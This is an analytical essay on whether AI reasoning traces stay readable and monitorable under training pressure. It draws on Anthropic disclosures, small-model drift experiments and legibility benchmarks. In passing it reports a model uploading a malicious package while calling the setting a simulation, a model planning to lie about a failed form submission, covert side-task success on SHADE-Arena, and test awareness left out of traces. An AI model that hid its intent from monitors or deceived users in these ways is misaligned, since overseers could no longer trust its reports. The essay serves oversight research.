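Fairly little public evidence supports Claude's reputation for clear reasoning traces. Claude did well in Jose's audit, though some of its scores may be for summaries of its traces. Anthropic has also published excerpts. One from the Claude 4 system card, which GasStationManager and Taucher (2025) discussed on a forum for the proof-checking program Lean, is easy to follow. In it, the model has to prove a theorem that it believes is false. It writes "Actually, let me think one more time" and reasons that Lean won't be able to prove a false theorem.

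Another sample comes from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, in a transcript Anthropic released. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its trace that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The trace is easy to read, but it's much harder to tell whether that belief explains what the model did.

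Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a better test than reading samples. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and checked whether the model could still solve them. If the model had learned to write "lantern" to mean "remainder", a paraphrase might change the word to "lamp" and lose the meaning, so accuracy should fall. Accuracy didn't fall, and Anthropic concludes that, in mathematics, Mythos Preview doesn't use its reasoning text in ways that people can't read.

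A model judge could miss a private code made of ordinary-looking sentences, but rewording the sentences would probably destroy the code. However, the test covers only mathematics, so it wouldn't pick up the changes of meaning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in o3's reasoning about graders and overseers.

### Direct pressure and imitation

Anthropic acknowledges that some of its early models "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". As nostalgebraist understands Anthropic's statements, the company supervised traces directly during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 generation. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

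Claude Opus 4 came out before that generation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that its graders could see its traces, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only Claude model whose full traces customers can read, is even older. So the Claude traces that outsiders can inspect most easily are probably among those that Anthropic shaped most directly.

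The effects of direct supervision continued after it stopped. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic fine-tuned it on transcripts from earlier models. It had trained those models on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to the models whose training discouraged harmful content in their traces. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. It also ran some of the transcripts through filters that could access the reasoning, which also favours some traces over others.

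Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that goals and values can pass between models through reasoning traces, even after filtering against some of those goals. A habit of writing clear English should pass on through imitation at least as easily, since nobody would filter it out.

### The accidental exposure to graders

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the reward code is the software that scores it. The error occurred in tasks that require using a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

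Exposure in those areas could have been much higher than the 8% average. If those areas made up a fifth of the training, for example, the reward code would have had access to the trace in about 40% of their episodes.

Anthropic later revised its figures in a risk report published on 14 August, a date given in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the new estimates:

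| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Roughly one episode in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 500 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 370 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 37 |

The estimate for Mythos Preview fell, possibly because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Mowshowitz still thinks the news is worse than before. His view is reasonable because the list includes four models that came after Mythos Preview, and he describes the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it found more such leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. It aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls, according to a news summary on the investor site Webull.

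Redwood counts this as at least the second independent accident. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training, when a little pressure might affect the finished model more.

Redwood thinks that Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to its reward code. If a share f of episodes expose their traces to that code, the chance that all 100 inputs are clean is (1 − f)^100. For Mythos Preview, where f was 5.1%, that chance is about 0.5%, so the check would almost certainly have worked. For Opus 4.6, where f was 0.2%, it is about 82%, so the check would probably have missed the error. Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the trace in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. Run on 2,000 Opus 4.6 episodes, the test would have about a 98% chance of including at least one with an exposed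 trace.

### How a grader could shape a trace

Reward code that has access to a trace doesn't always use it, since it may check only the final answer. But in some of the exposed episodes, the reward code included preference models, which score responses according to learned preferences.

Suppose Claude can't get an online form to submit, writes in its trace that it will tell the user the form went through, and then does so. A preference model given only the reply may reward it, while one also given the trace will probably give it a lower score. Training on that lower score can make Claude less likely to lie, or less likely to state in its trace that it plans to.

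Such a grader might also prefer tidy prose, so the accident could have helped keep Claude's traces readable. Nostalgebraist doubts that it had much effect. Anthropic's graders had received no instructions about what to do with the traces, and OpenAI's deliberate fine-tuning on o3's traces seems to have made them less readable. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The August estimates give another reason for doubt. They suggest that Mythos Preview's reward code had access to traces about 25 times as often as Opus 4.6's did. If accidental exposure were the main reason Claude's traces are readable, Opus 4.6's should be noticeably harder to follow. Anthropic has both models' full traces and could check.

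Imitation is a more plausible cause, because fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a trace, while a grader gives a single score for the whole episode.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt also guesses that the accidents were not the main source of pressure. He points out that Claude doesn't strongly distinguish between its trace and its reply, and sometimes does its thinking in the reply. Rewards for a clear, well-behaved reply could then change how it writes its trace, even if no grader reads the trace. This spillover would be hard to avoid, because developers have to train the replies.

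### What Claude's readability can prove

Schoen suspects that spillover has affected every Claude model and that new models pick up further habits from old traces. If he is right, every Claude model has had substantial pressure on its trace, so we can't use Claude models, or R1, to learn whether outcome rewards alone leave traces readable.

Mythos Preview still shows that a developer can train a very capable model with readable traces. It was Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, and its performance on software engineering tasks improved as it reasoned for longer. The paraphrase test suggests that, at least in mathematics, the useful part of its reasoning was in language people can read. Training pressure to keep traces readable might reduce accuracy, but measuring the loss would require a similar model trained without that pressure.

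Nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that a model starting reinforcement learning with clear English may keep using it because nothing pushes it toward anything else. On this view, it matters that Claude's traces stayed readable after Anthropic stopped supervising them directly. Schoen thinks the disclosures should count against this explanation because they revealed pressure that its supporters had not expected.

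The disclosures weaken the argument from Claude but don't refute it. Exposure in one episode out of 500 is a poor explanation for a model's whole writing style. But Claude started with readable traces partly because it imitated models that Anthropic had trained under direct pressure, so its legibility didn't arise by itself. The remaining disagreement is about whether the pressure has to continue. If a readable start is enough, a developer could fine-tune on clear traces once and then leave them alone. If it isn't, traces will drift whenever the pressure stops, and developers will have to keep training on the same traces they want to use for oversight.

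### Readable traces that reveal less

Continued pressure could weaken oversight. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Monitoring* that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent in the trace. A trace that hides intent could still score perfectly for legibility. Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains the 2025 finding for general readers.

Mythos Preview shows some signs of reduced openness. Anthropic tested it on SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and measures how often it completes the side task without being detected. In transcripts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. In April, Anthropic thought the exposure to graders might have had some effect on secret-keeping. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability,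 but saw no evidence of greater unfaithfulness.

The rise to 3.8% is weak evidence about the cause because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might conceal information better without any pressure on its trace. On a second test of the same kind, which Anthropic considers closer to its internal use of the model, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below its predecessor depending on the setting.

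Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, to check whether Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without mentioning this in its trace. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that this happened in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. That is a large gap for anyone who relies on traces to find out what a model has noticed. But the finding doesn't show that training taught the model to leave such suspicions out, because recognising a test may take so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write any of it down.

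Greenblatt thinks Claude's traces contain noticeably less of its reasoning than OpenAI models' traces contain of theirs, largely because of Anthropic's training. But he makes a similar distinction, expecting pressure on the trace mostly to reduce what a model writes when it doesn't need to write, and to do less to help it solve hard problems without writing. If so, passing remarks about tests and motives would disappear from the trace before the steps of a long plan did, and a monitor often needs those remarks to judge intent.

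Comparing Claude with OpenAI's models can't settle this, because OpenAI also accidentally let graders see the traces in some of the training of its recent models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. OpenAI's analysis of the consequences included evidence that monitorability had not suffered, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis.

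### What a controlled comparison would need

Separating a good start from continued pressure would take at least four training runs from the same pretrained model, with the same problems and the same rewards for correct answers:

| Starting point | Graders see only the answer | Graders also see the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on readable traces | Run A | Run B |
| Pretraining only | Run C | Run D |

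If a readable start is enough to keep traces legible, run A should stay readable throughout. If pressure toward legibility has to continue during training, A should become less readable while run B stays readable. Run C would resemble R1-Zero, and comparing it with run D would show whether graders that see the trace can make it legible without a readable start.

Pressure can easily reach the traces, so the readable traces for A and B should come from people, or from a model whose own traces have never been under pressure. In A and C, a program should check the answers, since a preference model that rewards well-written replies could change the traces through spillover. The runs would also need about as much reinforcement learning as a frontier model receives.

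Researchers would have to check each run for changes of meaning, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did with o3, and could test faithfulness with planted hints. Anthropic has done part of this. It trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems to see whether outcome rewards would make Claude's traces more faithful, and at first the rewards appeared to do so.

An easier test is possible with existing models. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Claude has more control over its traces in software engineering, where the leak didn't occur, than in the three areas where it did. Anthropic could compare Mythos Preview's traces on office tasks and software tasks, then do the same for Opus 4.8, which had far less exposure. If the leak changed how Claude reasons, the traces should differ more between the two kinds of task in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.8, unless the effect spread evenly to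 all tasks.

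## Small training runs in which language drifts

Outsiders can't run controlled comparisons on a model the size of Claude, but with small models they can choose the training pressure and read every trace. In late 2025, one team tried to induce language drift and mostly got junk text that the model didn't seem to use. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller reported a milder drift under plain outcome rewards and argued that it occurs when tasks are new to the model.

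### An attempt to cause drift

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* came out of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The team wanted to give researchers a model to study whose traces were unreadable but still useful. They started with two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They trained these with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Big-Math, a larger collection that includes olympiad problems. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

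The team varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the length budget:

| Pressure | Accuracy | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 plus a bonus for unpredictable wording | Rose or held steady | More and more nonsense tokens between readable steps |
| Temperature 1.3, or no bonus (GSM8K) | No figure given | Little or no nonsense |
| Reward for moving away from the starting model | Often stayed high | Readable reasoning, then long tails of repeated symbols |
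| The same reward at temperature 0.3 | Answers still correct | Often fully readable |
| Budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, mixed | 86.5% and 88.8% | Readable, with padding at 500 |
| Budget of 50 tokens on every problem | Fell (no figure given) | Close to 50 tokens, with little real reasoning |
| Budgets shrinking to 0–200 tokens | 47%, from a peak of 80% | Generally readable |

High temperature was the most effective way to get strange text. In the earlier example, 100,000 senseless tokens had a combined probability of 0.1%. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of picking one of them to about one in three. When an attempt succeeds despite containing senseless tokens, training reinforces those tokens along with the rest of the attempt.

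After training on about 64,000 Big-Math problems at a temperature of 1.5, the smaller model still wrote some nonsense when the team sampled it at 1, so the higher temperature had changed the model as well as the sampling. That run had no bonus for unpredictable wording, although the bonus had seemed necessary on GSM8K, and the team couldn't explain the difference. The team also couldn't explain why a control model trained at a temperature of 1 was less readable than this one on the problems it got wrong.

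### Whether the nonsense did any work

In one trace, the model works out how many weeks of babysitting would pay for an $800 phone. It subtracts $240 for a trade-in, divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week and gets 7. Between these steps it writes scraps of Korean, Thai and web-design code, but every calculation is in plain English. The team found the same pattern in almost all its examples and concluded that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish.

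Some tokens appear where a word should be, as in "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees". These mostly replace filler. Several recur across separate runs, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean". Tokens would be expected to recur if they were a code, but these might recur because the starting model gives them a slightly higher probability than other junk. The team suggested checking this but didn't report doing so.

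It also didn't fine-tune a model on outputs with only the nonsense deleted, a test that a reader had suggested for Jose's traces. Without that test, the conclusion depends on reading the traces. One commenter on the SPAR study expected a model to start using such tokens eventually, since they're already in its trace. The team thought this could happen in longer runs.

### Paying a model to move away

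The SPAR team rewarded the model for departing from its starting point by giving β, the weight of the KL penalty, a negative value. It tried four positive and four negative values between −0.1 and 0.1. If the bonus adds up over a trace and β is −0.05, a word that the model has made 500 times as likely adds about 0.31 to the reward, so four such words add more than a correct answer does.

The model earned the bonus by solving the problem in readable English and then repeating a pair of symbols for hundreds of tokens. When the team asked about such repetition, the model restated its reasoning or answer instead of explaining the repetition. Encoding the reasoning would have been harder and would have risked the reward for a correct answer. At a temperature of 0.3, even this filler often did not appear, probably because the model rarely sampled the unlikely tokens that training would have had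 to reinforce.

### Budgets that were too short, and too long

For its length experiments, the SPAR team used this reward, usually with α at 0.002:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |budget − length|

With a 10-token budget, the larger model still wrote about 270 tokens, which made sense because a correct answer of that length earns a reward of 0.48 and a wrong answer of exactly 10 tokens earns 0. But after about 30,000 problems with a 50-token budget, the model mostly wrote statements such as "The difference in their race times is known" and then guessed. A correct 270-token answer would have earned 0.56 with that budget, so the model did badly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. The team found no good example of reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still useful.

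Later work with the same kind of reward found damage of another sort. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of length pressure. They measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions:

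faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

It fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others. After training with length targets, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so they remained readable but had become poor predictors of the model's answers. Monitors could still usually detect when a planted suggestion had swayed an answer, except after very heavy compression.

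The only length target that produced gibberish was one that made a model write more than it needed to. A commenter on the SPAR study had trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events, and its traces kept shrinking because the task was too hard. A target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, produced normal traces. A target of 1,000 produced strange ones, and a target of 1,600 produced "complete gobbledygook". This is an anecdote, since the commenter had deleted the logs. A plausible explanation is that the model had to fill space and nothing in the reward required the filler to make sense.

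### Drift as a distance from human language

The SPAR team judged traces by reading them and by asking a language model to score them. Sullivan and Koller wanted a definition precise enough to prove things about. Let P be human language, treated as a distribution over prompts, traces and answers, and let π be the model. Then:

LD(π) = the average, over prompts x drawn from P, of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

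LD stands for language drift, and the dot for a trace and answer together. For each prompt, the formula compares what people would write next with what the model would. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only require that it exists.

Let R(π) be the expected reward. The three theorems, given informally earlier, are:

1. Over all training runs in which R never falls, sup LD(π) = ∞. The abbreviation "sup" means the least upper bound, so no limit on drift exists.
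2. Over all fine-tuning runs in which the fit to the examples never worsens, sup LD(π) ≤ γ for some finite γ.
3. For every ε ≥ 0 there is a δ > ε such that the highest R with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R with LD(π) ≤ ε.

The first proof constructs a path. Take the trace that people would be least likely to write for a prompt, and pair it with the correct answer. Then blend the starting model with one that always produces this pair:

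πₙ = (1/(n+1)) × starting model + (n/(n+1)) × model that always writes the pair

As n grows, the reward never falls and the human traces become vanishingly rare, so LD grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning allows drift but does not cause it by itself, and that a given fine-tuning run could drift further than a given reinforcement learning run.

### Whether limiting drift limits reward

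The third theorem has the most worrying implication, because it seems to make readable traces and high accuracy incompatible. It's true, but as Sullivan and Koller concede, the drift can come entirely from the answers. LD splits into two parts:

LD = drift in the traces + drift in the answers that follow them

Suppose the model writes exactly the traces people write, so the first part is zero. After these traces, people give the right answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. Training makes the model more accurate:

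| Model's answer probabilities | Calculation | Drift, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Same as people's | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) | 0.43 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9999) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.0001) | 1.34 |

Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.46 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The divergence can therefore grow without limit, while the reward can rise by at most another 0.0001. The model has become "less human" only by making fewer mistakes than people do.

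Sullivan and Koller reply that such traces have changed their meaning. This reply is stronger for tasks that people usually fail, but on those tasks a model can instead write correct reasoning that only a few people would produce. Such reasoning raises LD because it differs from typical human text, even though a competent reader could follow every step.

The theorem also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. As defined, LD penalizes a model for not writing what people write, including their mistakes, so a perfectly accurate model has infinite drift. The usual training penalty, KL(current model ‖ starting model), uses the opposite direction and penalizes a model for writing what its reference wouldn't. Measured this way, perfect accuracy in the example gives a drift of only ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. More generally, with this direction, some finite amount of drift always allows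 the maximum reward, and the third theorem no longer holds for every ε.

A tight limit could still reduce accuracy. If people get a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, perfect accuracy requires at least 6.9 nats of movement even under the reversed measure. Sullivan and Koller don't test the third theorem in their experiments, but they cite R1's language-consistency reward, which reduced accuracy slightly. Their broader conclusion, that developers must accept more drift to keep improving frontier models with this kind of training, goes further than the proof.

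### Thirty runs on grade-school problems

The experiments address the first two theorems. Sullivan and Koller took three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and trained each on GSM8K by reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from nothing up to nine-tenths of its length. Three other small models read each fragment without the question and guessed where it was heading. A guess counted if it matched the answer the trained model gave, right or wrong. The gaps below summarize the whole curve for reinforcement learning minus the curve for fine-tuning, so a negative number means that reinforcement learning gave less legible traces:

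| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The last column matters because it is hard to predict from a trace full of mistakes, and the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models made fewer mistakes. The gaps were no smaller between versions with similar accuracy, so accuracy can't easily explain them. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their traces. When they swapped a trace for one of similar length from another problem, the original answer became much less likely.

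The drift is mild. One problem asks what a dog's owner pays for a $100 grooming after a 30% discount. The reinforcement-trained Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", although the problem gives no price for the dog, and then correctly calculated $70. Another trace has "2 - 25 = 23" where it should subtract 2 from 25. A person can still work out what went wrong in these traces, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that some frontier traces are far less legible.

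A more serious problem is that Sullivan and Koller report no legibility scores for the untrained models. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate clear solutions to these same problems. Fine-tuning may therefore have made traces clearer, while reinforcement learning left the clumsy wording of a weak model roughly as it was. That would produce the same negative gaps without any drift under reinforcement learning.

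The same doubt applies to their finding that each run drifts in its own direction. When models from the other seeds read each trace, Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning understood one another less well than the fine-tuned ones did. But the fine-tuned models had all imitated the same solutions, so one would expect them to write alike. And in the SPAR study, separate runs often arrived at the same odd tokens.

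### The argument from new tasks

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen showed no drift because it already knew how to solve the problems. After answering, the untrained models went on to invent and answer new questions, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, and in another 41% of cases its first answer was right, so it could get about two-thirds of its eventual improvement just by learning to stop. The two figures total only 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so those models had to learn to solve problems they could rarely solve before.

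On this account, a model explores when it needs new behaviour, and it picks up some new wording as it does so because nothing ties the trace to ordinary language. If so, frontier training should be especially prone to drift, because its purpose is to teach models what they can't yet do.

Three models are too few to establish this. Gemma had the most to learn but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma rarely succeeding, which left it little to learn from. Qwen also differed from the other two in ways besides its familiarity with the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama generalizes worse than Qwen after reinforcement learning, and attributes such failures to reasoning that was already unfaithful before the training began. It may therefore be hard to tell whether drift in these runs came from the task's novelty or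 from a poor starting model.

Results from a broader set of tasks give little support to the account that learning something new degrades a trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks, then checked whether an outside model could recover an answer from the trace without seeing the question. This became harder on 17 tasks, but it reliably became easier on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. If the account were right, one might expect the most damage on those tasks.

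On the other tasks, the traces were too vague. The model wrote a general plan or restated the problem, and its answer hardly depended on the trace. When Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, it did about as well on the tasks with the emptiest traces. They could restore the missing steps with a little fine-tuning beforehand or an added reward. A check for strange words would not have detected that these steps were missing.

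### Why training tends to stay near its starting point

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much drift reinforcement learning tends to cause, which the theorem that drift has no upper limit does not address. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and adding no KL penalty. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model much less than fine-tuning did, and the model kept more of its other skills.

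The reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model nearest the starting one in KL divergence, among those the network can represent. Suppose that on some problem the starting model writes correct solutions in English 30% of the time, in Chinese 10% of the time and in lantern code 0.01% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. The nearest always-correct model keeps these successes in their old proportions, about 75% English, 25% Chinese and 0.02% lantern code, and is 0.92 nats from the starting model. A model that always wrote correct solutions in lantern code would earn the same reward but be 9.2 nats away.

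This is compatible with the theorem that only fine-tuning has a ceiling, because the two results concern different distances. Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far a model moves from its starting point, and fine-tuning can move it as far as the examples require. The ceiling in Sullivan and Koller's theorem is on distance from human language, and it exists because a fixed set of examples lies at a fixed distance from human language. A model that starts out readable and stays close to its starting point will stay readable, however far it could drift in theory.

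Other small runs also suggest that training draws on what a model already has. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. They could tell early stages from late ones by the model's activations at the final answer, but hardly at all by its activations during the reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) covers models that can answer with or without reasoning first. Training these models with reasoning switched off moved them toward the style they already used with reasoning on.

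Sullivan and Koller are right that a model has to move further to learn an unfamiliar task. If it starts with a success rate of s, the nearest model that always succeeds is ln(1/s) nats away, which is 0.92 when s is 40% and 6.9 when s is 0.1%. But if its rare successes are in English, the nearest solution is in English too, so unreadable wording needs another cause, such as an advantage in getting answers right or luck in a small sample of attempts.

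### Whether small runs predict large ones

Small runs could easily exaggerate drift. A model that starts with 2% accuracy has little good reasoning to build on, and at 1 billion parameters its English isn't very reliable either. Sullivan and Koller list no KL penalty among their settings and didn't first fine-tune the models on readable traces, although developers often do one or both. The SPAR team didn't get much nonsense until it used a temperature that it considers somewhat unrealistic.

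Small training runs could also miss drift that takes longer to develop. One of the SPAR runs on GSM8K lasted 234 steps, while DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small reasoning models for 800 steps. It scored monitorability by multiplying a monitor's success rate on traces that a planted hint had influenced by its success rate on those it hadn't. With mathematics training, the score rose by 0.11 within 300 steps and then fell by 0.04, so a run stopped at step 300 would have missed the decline. With a mixture of subjects, the score rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

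Small runs also differ from frontier training in task difficulty. Xiong and colleagues found that training on excessively hard problems brought almost no gain in monitorability, and that harder test problems produced less monitorable traces. Frontier developers train on problems unlike those in GSM8K, with traces far longer than the 256 tokens that Sullivan and Koller allowed. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds at frontier scale.

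So far, small runs also haven't reproduced the kind of drift that matters most for oversight. They have produced stray foreign tokens, repeated symbols, vague plans and muddled sentences, but none of these studies reports an ordinary word taking on a lasting new meaning, as "watchers" and "redwood" seem to have done in o3. That kind of change may require more training than anyone outside the large developers can afford, or it may come from something particular to OpenAI's methods.

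This fits poorly with the claim that drift appears mainly in small or poorly regularized runs. The small runs produced gibberish only under extreme settings, and drifted mildly or not at all under ordinary ones. The strangest recurring vocabulary on record comes from one of the largest runs of its time. Small size alone therefore seems a poor explanation for drift. Poor regularization may still explain it, but to test that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a KL penalty on tasks it can barely do, and score its traces before and after training.

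## Whether weaker models can follow the traces of stronger ones

A trace in ordinary English can still leave out steps its reader needs. This matters for oversight because developers may want small, cheap models to monitor large ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon University tested how well small models could use the traces of twelve open-weight reasoning models. They concluded that the most accurate and most efficient models wrote the least useful traces. If that is right, traces could become harder to follow as models improve, even without language drift. The paper's scores support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about accuracy.

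### How transfer utility works

The study covers 84,396 traces from three tasks: 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,598 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Another version of the paper has 99,528 traces and uses word puzzles instead of the LSAT.

The main measure is transfer utility, which the researchers calculate as follows:

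1. A reasoning model solves a problem correctly, and a program splits its trace into sentences.
2. A weaker model receives the problem and the first three sentences, as if it had written them itself, and continues to an answer.
3. The weaker model tries again with the first six sentences, then nine, and so on up to the full trace. Each attempt scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
4. The researchers divide the trace into 50 equal slices, average the scores within each slice, and then average the slices.

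They used two weak readers, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and averaged their results.

Here is an invented example with four slices, using the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462:

| Share shown | Next line of the full trace | Reader | Next line of the terse trace | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | "1071 divided by 462 leaves 147." | Wrong | "Use Euclid's algorithm." | Wrong |
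| 50% | "462 divided by 147 leaves 21." | Right | "The quotients are 2, 3 and 7." | Wrong |
| 75% | "147 divided by 21 leaves nothing." | Right | "The last nonzero remainder is the answer." | Wrong |
| 100% | "The answer is 21." | Right | "The answer is 21." | Right |

The full trace has a transfer utility of 0.75 and the terse one 0.25, although both are correct and in plain English. Transfer utility is close to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage, except that the reader is a small model. Sullivan and Koller had models guess the answer from a partial trace without seeing the problem, whereas the reader here sees the problem as well.

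A second score measures how evenly the help is spread. If h(i) is the share of traces for which the reader first succeeds in slice i, then:

evenness = −Σ h(i) × ln h(i) / ln 50

Evenness is 0 if the first success always comes in the same slice and 1 if it is equally likely to come in any slice.

The other measures, length, redundancy and backtracking, don't involve a weak reader. Length is the number of tokens. Redundancy is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, according to a program that compares their meanings. For backtracking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the steps where a model abandoned an earlier approach. Its counts ranked 60 traces in roughly the same order as two human annotators did (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical order).

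### The rankings

These are averages over the three tasks, ordered by transfer utility:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Redundancy | Backtracking steps | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 31% | 3.2 | 61% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 18% | 2.0 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 70% | 4,767 | 22% | 2.3 | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 16% | 5.5 | 52% |
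| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 24% | 5.1 | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 33% | 5.5 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 686 | 10% | 0.8 | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 696 | 11% | 1.0 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 2,141 | 8% | 3.0 | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 23% | 5.2 | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 1,462 | 7% | 1.8 | 43% |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 960 | 14% | 1.4 | 42% |

The headline finding fits OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are the most accurate and rank ninth and eleventh for transfer utility, but not Kimi K2 Thinking and R1, which are the next most accurate and rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues describe the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility as weakly negative, reporting it as −0.35 in the main text and −0.39 in the appendix.

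Even that probably overstates the link, because they pooled results from all three tasks. The reasoning models did worst on GPQA, averaging 50% accuracy compared with 83% on MATH, but the weak readers did better with GPQA traces, partly because they could guess among four options. This difference between tasks alone produces a negative correlation. Within each task, the published scores give correlations of only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT. With twelve models, none is distinguishable from zero.

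The paper is also inconsistent about which problems were used. In the main text, the researchers say they used only problems that every reasoning model solved. In the appendix, they describe using every problem that the trace's own model solved. Under the second method, a stronger model's traces would cover more hard problems, so weak readers would fail more often even if the traces were just as clear. OpenReasoning solved 29% of the GPQA questions and gpt-oss-120b solved 70%, so the effect could be large. Comparing the two models only on problems they both solved would fix this.

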